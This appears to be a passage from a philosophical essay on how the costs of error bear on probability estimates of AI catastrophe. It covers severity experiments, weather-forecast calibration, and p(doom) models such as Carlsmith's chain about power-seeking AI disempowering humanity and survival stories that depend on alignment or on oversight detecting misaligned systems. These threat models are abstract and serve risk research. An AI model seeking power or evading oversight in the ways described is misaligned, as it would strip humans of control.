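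There is also no obviously neutral place to start. Pettigrew describes his six-year-old godson watching the 2020 American election, knowing the names of the three candidates and almost nothing else. The boy could give each candidate a third, or he could give a half to Joe Biden winning and split the other half between the other two. Pettigrew once argued for equal shares in such cases and now rejects that argument. With AI, giving equal shares to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" puts the starting probability of catastrophe at 50%, while giving equal shares to extinction, permanent loss of control, mass harm and none of these puts it at 75%. Hardly anyone would defend either figure, but more sensible methods face the same difficulty.

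Ada would count the harm twice if she used ethics to choose between rationally permissible credences. Suppose 1% and 20% are both permissible, and she picks 20% because underestimating the danger would be so much worse. This would extend to credences what Quanbeck and Worsnip say about outright belief. But even though her prior is permissible, the harm will count again when she multiplies her probability by M, just as it did with the weighted score. A Jeffreyan can therefore admit that the evidence leaves a range of reasonable credences and still insist that nobody should use the costs of error to pick one. However, the Jeffreyan can't present the chosen number as required by the evidence.

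### How far inductive risk reaches

Two recent papers defend Jeffrey. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, two leading defenders of Rudner's conclusion, have not refuted Jeffrey's objection or Levi's. Hatchwell wants the defence to succeed because letting values into science through inductive risk conflicts with principles of science ethics, and draws on epistemologists' theories of rational belief to argue that scientists would do well to model their beliefs as Bayesian credences. The scoring-rule results support this position to the extent that they show how someone can have a credence, and even care unequally about the two errors, without the costs of error changing it. The results do not determine which credence to have, which is a limitation of any Bayesian defence when the evidence is as thin as it is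 for AI.

Magnus (2018) argues in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* that even if a scientist always has some degree of belief in every hypothesis, that degree of belief might reflect the scientist's prior more than the weight of the evidence. The scientist therefore still has to judge whether it rests on enough evidence to be worth reporting. Reporting a range instead helps only to a limited extent, since saying that the probability lies between 0 and 1 conveys no information.

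Like Rudner's own objection, this is stronger against published numbers than against credences. Magnus holds that forming any belief involves weighing error against truth. *The scope of inductive risk* lists four values, which are how good or bad it is to believe a claim, or not to believe it, if it is true and if it is false. These fit outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. Someone with a 5% credence in catastrophe has accepted neither that it will happen nor that it won't, and under a proper score, no weighing of the two errors would give them a reason to change that credence.

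Magnus also describes cases in which somebody else has made the trade-off between errors. A student who applies the conventional 5% significance level may not know that it balances false positives against false negatives. A physicist who orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue needn't know what compromises went into its design. Magnus concludes that the values in a scientific judgment may belong to an institution, or to people who settled a convention long ago, and adopts the term "value inertia" for their persistence. Values can persist in probability estimates in the same way. If Ben takes his starting probability from an earlier report whose writers rounded up to be safe, his 5% will be slightly higher because of their caution, even if he never thinks about the costs of error himself.

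Speakers at the annual conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP 2026) argued that Jeffrey's division of labour fails even if scientists report only their credences. Policy makers rarely give scientists a finished list of hypotheses to assign probabilities to. Scientists help to decide which actions, possible states of the world and outcomes are worth considering, and the speakers cited the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example. These choices are made before the probabilities are estimated, and they do not affect the argument about whether stakes can rationally change a credence.

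## Experiments on severity and judged probability

Gao's defence of stake-sensitive credences includes the factual claim that people's confidence changes when more depends on it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people judge an event more probable because it would be worse. This is hard to test with real events, because very bad events tend to be rare and people overestimate the frequency of rare events even when they are harmless. Radiographers in one study overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather, but rarity could explain both errors just as well as severity could. To isolate the effect of severity, an experimenter has to make an event worse without making it rarer.

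### The poisoned orchard

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether severity affects judged probability using an imaginary orchard. Online volunteers looked at a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. Some volunteers read that the bad apples were sour. Others read that they were fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there despite his warnings. Everyone then estimated the chance that an apple the daughter picked at random would be bad.

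Both groups saw the same three grids, in which yellow cells filled less than 5%, half and more than 90% of the space. The correct answer was on the screen throughout, but counting the cells would have taken far too long. Any consistent difference between the groups therefore had to come from the story.

The people who read about poison gave higher estimates on all three grids. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the study with 100 new people, and again with 227 people, new colours and more closely matched stories. The effect was small, with severity accounting for about 9% of the relevant variation in the first study, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. The test statistics imply average gaps of roughly five, three and three percentage points. People were also poor at judging the smallest probability, whichever story they read. In the first two studies, those who read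 about sour apples gave an average of 13% for the grid that was less than 5% yellow.

Harris also ran two studies, not included in the paper, in which severity made no difference to judged probability. A bomber is running out of fuel and must drop its bomb, which will fall either harmlessly in a river or on the surrounding land. The land is empty fields in one version and a city whose inhabitants would all die in the other. People judged the bomb equally likely to hit the land in both versions, although a city is a much greater loss than one child.

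The difference may be that nobody can do anything about the bomb, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. Harris and colleagues tested this by giving every participant the poisonous-apple story and varying what the farmer could do. One group read that he had no feasible steps left. The other read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter. The second group's estimates were about three points higher on average, though the groups did not differ on the grid that was almost all yellow.

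A final study, with 205 people, used a scenario about debris falling from training aircraft. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for advice, but not when it had no other site to use. This evidence is weaker, because the overall interaction between severity and control was not significant and the result depends on comparisons planned in advance. Still, the orchard results are hard to explain by fear alone, because the apples were just as deadly when the farmer could do nothing.

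### Weber's explanation

Harris and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea that Weber (1994) had used in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* to connect several areas of psychology. When people have to give a single best estimate, they consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do and shift the estimate to avoid the worse one. For example, if a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer, a patient who underestimates the probability may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it will have a few unnecessary check-ups. Weber and Denis Hilton found that people who thought themselves equally prone to skin cancer and to stomach trouble took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it referred to cancer.

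The same thing happens with prices. In an experiment that Weber describes, people judged the true value of a used car from several valuations, some acting as the buyer's agent and others as the seller's. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low valuations, and the sellers' agents gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with an old Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle values at $1,800. Someone who gives the mechanic's valuation 70% of the weight should arrive at $2,150. A buyer worried about overpaying subtracts a quarter of the $500 gap between the valuations and says $2,025, while a seller worried about selling too cheaply adds the same amount and says $2,275.

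Weber regards such shifts as a response to people's circumstances rather than a failure of reasoning. The shifts can also be in the opposite direction if a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger.

The shifts in the orchard experiment were much smaller than the weighted-loss formula prescribes. Moving from 50% to 53% corresponds to treating an underestimate as only about 1.13 times as bad as an overestimate, but almost everyone thinks a child's death is much worse than an unnecessary fence.

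### Changed beliefs or cautious reports

The volunteers may have come to believe that a poisonous apple was more likely, in which case error costs changed their credences, or they may have thought 50% and told the farmer 55% to be safe, in which case error costs changed only the probability they reported. Harris finds the question difficult to settle but leans towards changed beliefs. One weak reason is that the participants who got in touch afterwards asked only how accurate they had been. A better reason comes from a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit. The guesses were too optimistic even though the other side never saw them. When the participants learned the real limits, some stuck to their guesses and decided that their opponents were lying.

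But that experiment was about prices, and bargainers may have their own reasons to be optimistic. The fence study also fits cautious reporting fairly well, since the estimates rose when a worried father was going to act on them. One way to separate the two explanations would be to ask for a second, private estimate after the advice and pay for it under a proper scoring rule. If that estimate fell back to 50%, the earlier increase would have come from cautious reporting.

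In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flood damage, so the participants did not need to estimate it. They then asked the professionals to place a warning on a grid with four rows for likelihood and four columns for severity. Although the professionals could show severity by their choice of column, they tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability. Since they already had the number, severity apparently changed their warnings and not their beliefs about likelihood.

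The results varied by country. A pilot study found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and the main study found it in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. In every country, though, forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. Few seem to have adopted this as a policy. When forecasters were asked to choose between two ways of issuing a warning, only 17% to 32% in each country picked the one that raised the likelihood because the impact was severe.

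The same forecasters then translated warnings back into percentages, and overall they gave higher percentages when the impact was severe. They did not allow for the possibility that whoever issued the warning had already made it stronger because of the severity. The sender and the reader therefore both adjust for the severity of the same storm, which counts it twice.

Like Jeffrey, Liefgreen and colleagues would ideally give everyone accurate probabilities and let them set their own thresholds for acting. But they add that forecasters who distrust their own probabilities can rationally shift them towards the safer error. That seems right if the forecaster is in effect making the decision. Readers who decide for themselves would be better off with the unadjusted number and a statement of how uncertain it is.

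### Wishful thinking and liking

There is little evidence that people also judge very good outcomes to be more probable, as they would if they simply confused how much an outcome matters with how likely it is. In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for this effect in about 1,300 probability judgments and found it in only 30% of them. A 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl also found little evidence that wanting something directly raises its judged probability. In a classic card experiment, people predicted more often that they would draw a marked card if it won them something, but later work suggests that they were guessing hopefully while keeping a realistic idea of the odds.

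Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having a stake in an outcome, good or bad, makes people aroused, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) also reports an unsuccessful search for a bias that comes from motivation alone.

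Outside the laboratory, people do seem to believe what they want to. Football fans overrate their own team even when they are betting money. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggest that fans may judge fairly from biased evidence, since they know far more about their own team's strengths. A person who spends all day reading about ways AI could go wrong might similarly reach a high p(doom). Their choice of what to read would influence the estimate, even if they weighed everything they read impartially.

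Research on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by how one feels about them, found an effect in the opposite direction to the orchard's. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, and those people then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its dangers. Someone excited about what AI could do for medicine might therefore underrate its risks. But people in such studies usually rate how risky something is, which mixes the probability of harm with the amount of harm. People may also reasonably like a technology more because they think it is safe, so a correlation between enthusiasm and low risk estimates doesn't by itself show a bias.

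Strong feelings can also make people ignore probabilities altogether. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of precautions because they neglect how unlikely the disaster is. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people's feelings about an emotionally charged outcome hardly changed as its probability went from 1% to 99%. Someone who demands a halt to AI development may have a 2% credence in catastrophe and be paying no attention to it, and in that case it would be a mistake to infer a high credence from the demand.

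People also differ in how gloomy they are in general. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* (2026) tested a questionnaire on the biased expectations that go with depressive symptoms. It found one main factor for good events and one for bad events, but each explained less than half of the variation in people's estimates. Temperament could therefore explain some of the disagreement about AI even if no one considered the costs of error.

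### A one-in-five chance of rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of the company's forecasts against the weather at 42 places. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate.

The data clearly show the overstatement, but they can't show which of two explanations is right. One is that error costs shaped the forecasts. A viewer who gets soaked on a day with a 5% forecast will be angrier than one who carries an umbrella for nothing, so the company may have rounded small chances up to keep its viewers. Bickel and Kim suggest that the cause was instead the way forecasts were edited. The company's forecasters did not edit the probability directly. They changed the description, say from "partly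 cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit. Everything up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all those probabilities as nearly the same.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later compared the company's forecasts with those of the US National Weather Service at 734 weather stations from 2008 to 2010. The table shows average forecasts from both papers. Cool months are October to March.

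| Forecasts | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, same day, 2004–06 | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| The Weather Channel, one day ahead, cool months, 2008–10 | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| The Weather Channel, one day ahead, warm months, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, one day ahead, cool months, 2008–10 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, one day ahead, warm months, 2008–10 | 18.9% | 22.0% |

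The public agency understated the chance of rain, and many of its individual probabilities were inaccurate. Part of the understatement arose because the agency rarely displayed chances below 20% and the researchers counted a blank as zero. The later study also left out same-day forecasts, where the company's overstatement had been largest, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether commercial motives inflate small probabilities.

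Worries about the audience did affect The Weather Channel's numbers in another way. According to Bickel and colleagues, it avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought people would take that as an admission of ignorance. But 50% was more than twice the usual chance of rain, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies asked about AI catastrophe, and a direct test may not exist yet, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could ask two groups of AI experts the same question, with the same wording and definition of catastrophe, and tell only one group that a regulator would act on the answers.

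On Weber's account, the result should depend on what the experts think can be done. Those who believe a warning could prevent a catastrophe should give higher estimates when a regulator is listening, or lower ones if they worry more about overregulation. Those who think the outcome is already fixed are in the same position as the people judging the bomber, and should not change their estimates.

The size of any effect is much harder to predict. Most participants in the orchard experiment were lay people with nothing at stake, and the imaginary loss was one child. They also had a grid in front of them that showed the right answer. No such grid exists for AI, and Liefgreen and colleagues expect severity to matter more when forecasters have no definite probability to work from. However, Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never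 experienced one.

The experiments also provide almost no evidence about tiny probabilities. The lowest probability in the orchard experiment was a little under 5%, and people misjudged it badly even when the apples were only sour. If the evidence supported a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, we could not infer from these results how far dread would shift people's estimates.

A shift as small as the one in the orchard experiment could matter a good deal for estimates of a few per cent. Adding three percentage points would turn Ada's 2% into 5%, and could change the verdict of anyone whose threshold lies between the two. But a shift of that size could not explain why one expert says 1% and another says 50%.

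## Estimates multiplied out from a chain of premises

A few philosophers have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe by breaking it into a chain of smaller claims, putting a probability on each and multiplying them together. Showing these steps makes it easier to find out why one person says 1% and another says 50%. Anyone can redo the multiplication and look for steps where the costs of error might have affected the probability.

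Carlsmith (2021) built an early chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. Carlsmith sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

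| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
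| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and says he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six original figures unchanged. Raising just the two 40% figures to 56% would about double the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

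Error costs play no part in the arithmetic. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that one might find the possibility of a higher risk especially worrying, but he doesn't raise the 5% because of it, as Jeffrey would want. He is less sure that his probabilities are free of other influences. He talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom are in that group because they worry about it, and he expects this to influence his thinking in ways unrelated to the truth. Fear of a catastrophe could therefore affect an estimate through the people the estimator talks to.

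The number of premises may also affect the estimate, because people are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who never goes above 80% can reach at most 51% with three premises and 26% with six. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also points out that a short chain can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

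### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), turn the question round and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
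- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Doom happens only if all four fail. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that each story comes true, given that the ones before it have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

The result depends heavily on the inputs, as Cappelen and colleagues show with five imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
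|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine. So large disagreements about doom can come from several moderate disagreements about smaller questions, even if everyone in the table cares equally about the end of humanity. A sixth person gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. The preprint puts this person's P(doom) between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

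Cappelen and colleagues think that each story faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would have to last thousands of years while every country had a reason to break it. They conclude that the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to keep P(doom) down to 5%.

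They also say that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. That sounds like a decision about which mistake is worse, but the formula doesn't include it. Carlsmith's premises, when negated, are survival stories too. For instance, his 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070 is roughly the chance of a technical plateau lasting until then. Someone with settled probabilities would get the same estimate from the premises as from the survival stories, but someone without them might not, because reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimate when the claims are steps toward doom and raises it when they are ways to survive.

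### Splitting oversight in two

The moderate optimist's 50% for every story looks like a natural choice for someone who has no idea what will happen. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that it isn't. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably have to use AI to oversee it, and that will work only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each of them half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, the methods that depend on it have failed as well. That leaves oversight with a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, so

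P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

The change from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. Grossi calls it roughly 33%, possibly from dividing the 3.125-point difference by the new figure instead of the old one. Grossi then separates out a third kind of oversight, which amounts to banning the research and so fails if the ban has failed. This raises P(doom) to 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues could make the obvious reply that the 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so there is nothing to subtract. Grossi thinks someone who is really ignorant shouldn't have started with 50% there. Both are trying to spread probability evenly, but over different lists of possibilities, and Grossi concedes that the principle of spreading it evenly is controversial. Pettigrew's godson had the same difficulty with the three candidates.

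A different change to the list makes the number fall. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth story, "some other way of surviving", and gives it 50% too, P(doom) halves to 3.125%. If the fifth story then turns out to contain four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi's highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, with no new evidence about AI and no change in anybody's values. Grossi concludes that we can sensibly give doom only a number that is conditional on some assumption about the stories nobody has listed, not an unconditional number or even a range.

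### Stories that nobody has listed

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung gives an example of a neglected story in which many superhuman AI systems exist, most or all of them with goals that conflict with ours, but none can take over because the others would stop any that tried. Humans may have avoided destroying themselves for a similar reason, since nobody can do it alone and people who want to would struggle to organize a large group.

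Dung doesn't think it would help to stretch the definition of oversight to cover this case, or to add "anything else" to the list, because people choosing their numbers can't estimate the probability of a scenario they haven't thought of. Survival stories therefore tend to overestimate the risk, while chains of premises tend to underestimate it because they cover only some of the routes to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Dung suggests using survival stories for an upper bound and chains of premises for a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

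This check is useful but hard to apply to the published figures. Carlsmith's revised estimate of over 10% by 2070 is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, which covers a few thousand years. The two may still be consistent, because they are about different events. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting collapse in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Carlsmith might count that as disempowerment. The bounds also hold only if the individual probabilities are about right. A chain that leaves out half the routes to disaster can still give too high an estimate if one premise is assigned 65% when it should be 20%.

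In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You think of the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. You may have missed something, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

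The comparison with missing a party seems too generous. We know the usual reasons people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has watched a civilization live through the arrival of superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe the four stories as one useful way to divide up the possible futures, not the only correct way, and say that later work may refine it.

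### What somebody has to accept first

This is a problem for Jeffrey's view that a scientist can report a probability without accepting any hypotheses. To arrive at 6.25%, someone has to accept a list of four stories, and accepting a slightly different list gives 9.375%. A Jeffreyan can say that Rudner's claim that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it is just wordplay, but the choice of list is harder to dismiss because we can see how much it changes the estimate.

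Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, had already extended Rudner's argument to choices like this one. Using studies of dioxin as examples, she argued that throughout their research, not only when they decide whether to accept the final result, scientists need to consider the harm their errors might do. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, give the example of a researcher who is testing whether a chemical causes cancer and finds some tumours that could be either malignant or benign. The researcher might count them all as malignant, because it would be worse to call a dangerous chemical safe than to call a safe one dangerous. Douglas thinks this is appropriate provided that it is very unclear which option would give the most accurate results, the options tend towards different errors, and some of those errors are foreseeably worse than others.

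The choice between premises and survival stories appears to meet all three. Nobody knows which method is more accurate. If Dung is right, the two methods err in opposite directions, and many people think missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. On Douglas's account, Ada could reasonably choose survival stories for that reason, before she assigned any probabilities.

Daniel Steel applies the same reasoning to the probabilities themselves. Bayes' rule needs a prior and likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. People often have only vague degrees of belief about these, or none. As Parker and Winsberg summarize the argument, scientists therefore have to decide how to represent these probabilities, for instance with a uniform or a normal distribution. In *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015), Steel argues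 that people accept or reject these probabilities as they do other claims, and that if Rudner's argument is sound, the costs of error can affect how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis. His earlier paper, *Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013), adopts the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's theory that accepting a claim means using it as a premise. In this sense, unlike the one Jeffrey took from de Finetti, people can accept a claim without acting as if they knew it to be true.

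Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise fits this description quite well. He says he finds the question hard to think about, and he calls his numbers unstable. It seems more likely that he chose 40% as a reasonable figure for the calculation than that he already held a belief of exactly that strength. This doesn't show that he considered the costs of error when he chose it, but Steel's point is that he could have done so without contradicting the evidence.

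Eric Winsberg's version comes from climate science, where researchers derive probabilities from the spread of results across a set of computer models. Scientists have built these models over decades, and the evidence often didn't determine which process to add next or how to simplify it. In Parker's reconstruction, Winsberg argues that social values settled these choices when the evidence didn't. Different values would have led to different models, and so to different probabilities. No one can now work out how much difference each choice made, because there were too many and they interact.

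### Correcting for the method

The standard Bayesian answer is that a method's bias does no harm if people know about it and allow for it. Suppose a researcher who follows the cautious rule of counting doubtful tumours as malignant flags 90% of the chemicals that cause cancer and 30% of the harmless ones. With a stricter rule, the researcher would flag 60% and 5%. If a chemical had an even chance of being dangerous before the test, a positive result makes that chance 75% under the cautious rule and 92% under the strict one. A scientist who knows the laboratory used the cautious rule will say 75%. The choice of rule affects what the laboratory can learn, but the rule's caution inflates the probability only if the scientist treats the result as though it came from the strict rule.

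Winsberg replies that nobody can do this for a climate model. It should be easier for AI catastrophe, where the whole model is four or six numbers. Carlsmith invites readers who disagree with his 65% to replace it, and Grossi showed in a few lines how a different list would change the estimate.

But people can only partly correct for these errors. If Dung is right, we know which way each method errs, but not by how much. Carlsmith calls his extra point or two "especially unprincipled". If Ada chose survival stories out of caution, she should lower her answer to allow for the stories she has missed, but she has no good way to decide whether to take off one point or ten. If she takes off too little, her caution will still be raising her estimate, and it will count a second time when she compares that estimate with her cautious threshold.

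She also can't escape the problem by putting the model aside and asking herself what she thinks. Parker and Winsberg point out that scientists who work with a model for years come to think about the subject in its terms, so their personal judgments aren't independent of it. Carlsmith similarly doubts that his reformulations do much to remove bias, partly because he has got used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

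### Convenience, habit and priorities

Factors other than error costs can settle what the evidence leaves open. Parker replies to Winsberg that modellers may choose to model a process because they are experts on it, or because a leading group has included it and everyone now expects it. Those reasons are practical and have little to do with ethics. Most of the reasons Carlsmith gives for his choices are also practical. He divided the argument into six premises because the pieces felt about the right size. He chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers should live to see whether the claims are true. He notes that a later date would raise the estimate, but he doesn't say that he chose 2070 to guard against one kind of mistake.

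People don't always know or report their motives. Parker's argument shows only that values *need not* fill the gap. A Jeffreyan might take little comfort in this, because the evidence no more determines an estimate that depends on what was convenient than one that depends on what its author feared.

Parker also thinks that such choices matter less when scientists give rougher estimates. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Grossi's first change, from 6.25% to 9.375%, would therefore leave the label the same. The second change, to 10.4%, would put the estimate just above that limit, and adding the unlisted stories would lower it to "exceptionally unlikely", which means at most 1%. Rough categories can make a small disagreement about the list of stories irrelevant, but not one that changes the estimate by a factor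 of 27.

In their joint paper, Parker and Winsberg argue that social values influence some probabilities through scientists' priorities, not through the costs of error. Ideally, scientists would work out P(H | e & B), the probability of a hypothesis H given new evidence e and everything else they know, B. That is usually too hard, so they replace B with a simplified version, B′, which includes a model. How they simplify depends on what they most want to get right. A German weather agency might work hardest on predicting German rainfall, because that matters most to the people it serves. With other priorities, it would have given a different probability of rain in Hamburg, but its priorities give it no reason to make that probability higher or lower.

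The same could be true of AI. A researcher who thinks that loss of control is the most important danger will model it in detail and leave other dangers out. That choice reflects a value, though it isn't the influence that Rudner described. As a result, people who mainly fear the misuse of AI will learn less from Carlsmith's estimate, just as people in a country that no forecasting agency prioritizes may get poorer flood warnings.

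Parker leaves one argument against Jeffrey unrefuted, the modern version of Rudner's objection that any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain. She shows this is a practical problem by describing experts who publish estimates they would not fully endorse. A 2009 report on the future climate of the United Kingdom advised people that they could use its probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels, but acknowledged elsewhere that it had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Some climate researchers worried that decision makers would take such figures at face value and that people would suffer as a result.

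Carlsmith is in a similar position, though he is open about it. He asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative, and says he published them because writing only "significant risk" would have made disagreements harder to pin down. He had to judge the good and harm that publishing would do, whether or not any such judgment affected the 5% estimate.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

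Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, involves values in another way. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe, loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Whether disempowerment would do this depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the world, and partly on what makes a future good. Some people expect all highly intelligent beings to converge on the same worthwhile goals. Others might think that a world of happy, conscious AI systems would be worth almost as much as a human one. Either group should give the premise a much lower probability than Carlsmith's 95%. Lowering it to 50% would reduce the final estimate from 5.1% to 2.7%.

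So a moral judgment can change this probability by nearly half, but it isn't a judgment about the cost of error. Suppose someone discovers a way to make AI safe that costs almost nothing. F, the cost of a false alarm, would be tiny, so treating the danger as real would make sense even at a very low probability. But the discovery would give nobody a reason to change the 95%, because it has no bearing on how good a future without human control would be.

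A Jeffreyan can stop after the fifth premise, report a 5.4% chance that AI will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and let readers decide how bad that would be. For those who keep the sixth premise, M, the cost of a missed danger, should be the cost of missing an *existential catastrophe*. Someone who lowers the sixth probability because they suspect that disempowerment might turn out well shouldn't lower M as well, since that would count the same doubt twice.

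The definition of doom in the survival stories involves a similar judgment. Kate Vredenburgh objected that it leaves out a future in which people survive for a very long time but live badly. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that different definitions are useful for different theoretical and practical purposes. Including that future could only raise P(doom), even if a person's expectations about AI stayed the same. Error costs might influence the choice of definition, if someone widened it for fear of overlooking some disaster. Readers can see which definition was used and ask for a separate estimate under each one, but they can't tell how much caution, if any, went into an estimate of 40%.

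## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Carlsmith chose his own probabilities and explained each one. Most other published figures for AI risk come from surveys, in which researchers ask many people for a number and report the median or the mean. Jeffrey wanted scientists to give their probabilities to the people who have to act. That can work for AI catastrophe only if experts have fairly definite credences about it and surveys can measure them.

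### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

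For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilizational-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The average probability they gave to catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the risks if organizations and governments added no new measures against AI risks. If organizations and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average was above 10% for only five, though still above 5% for all 24.

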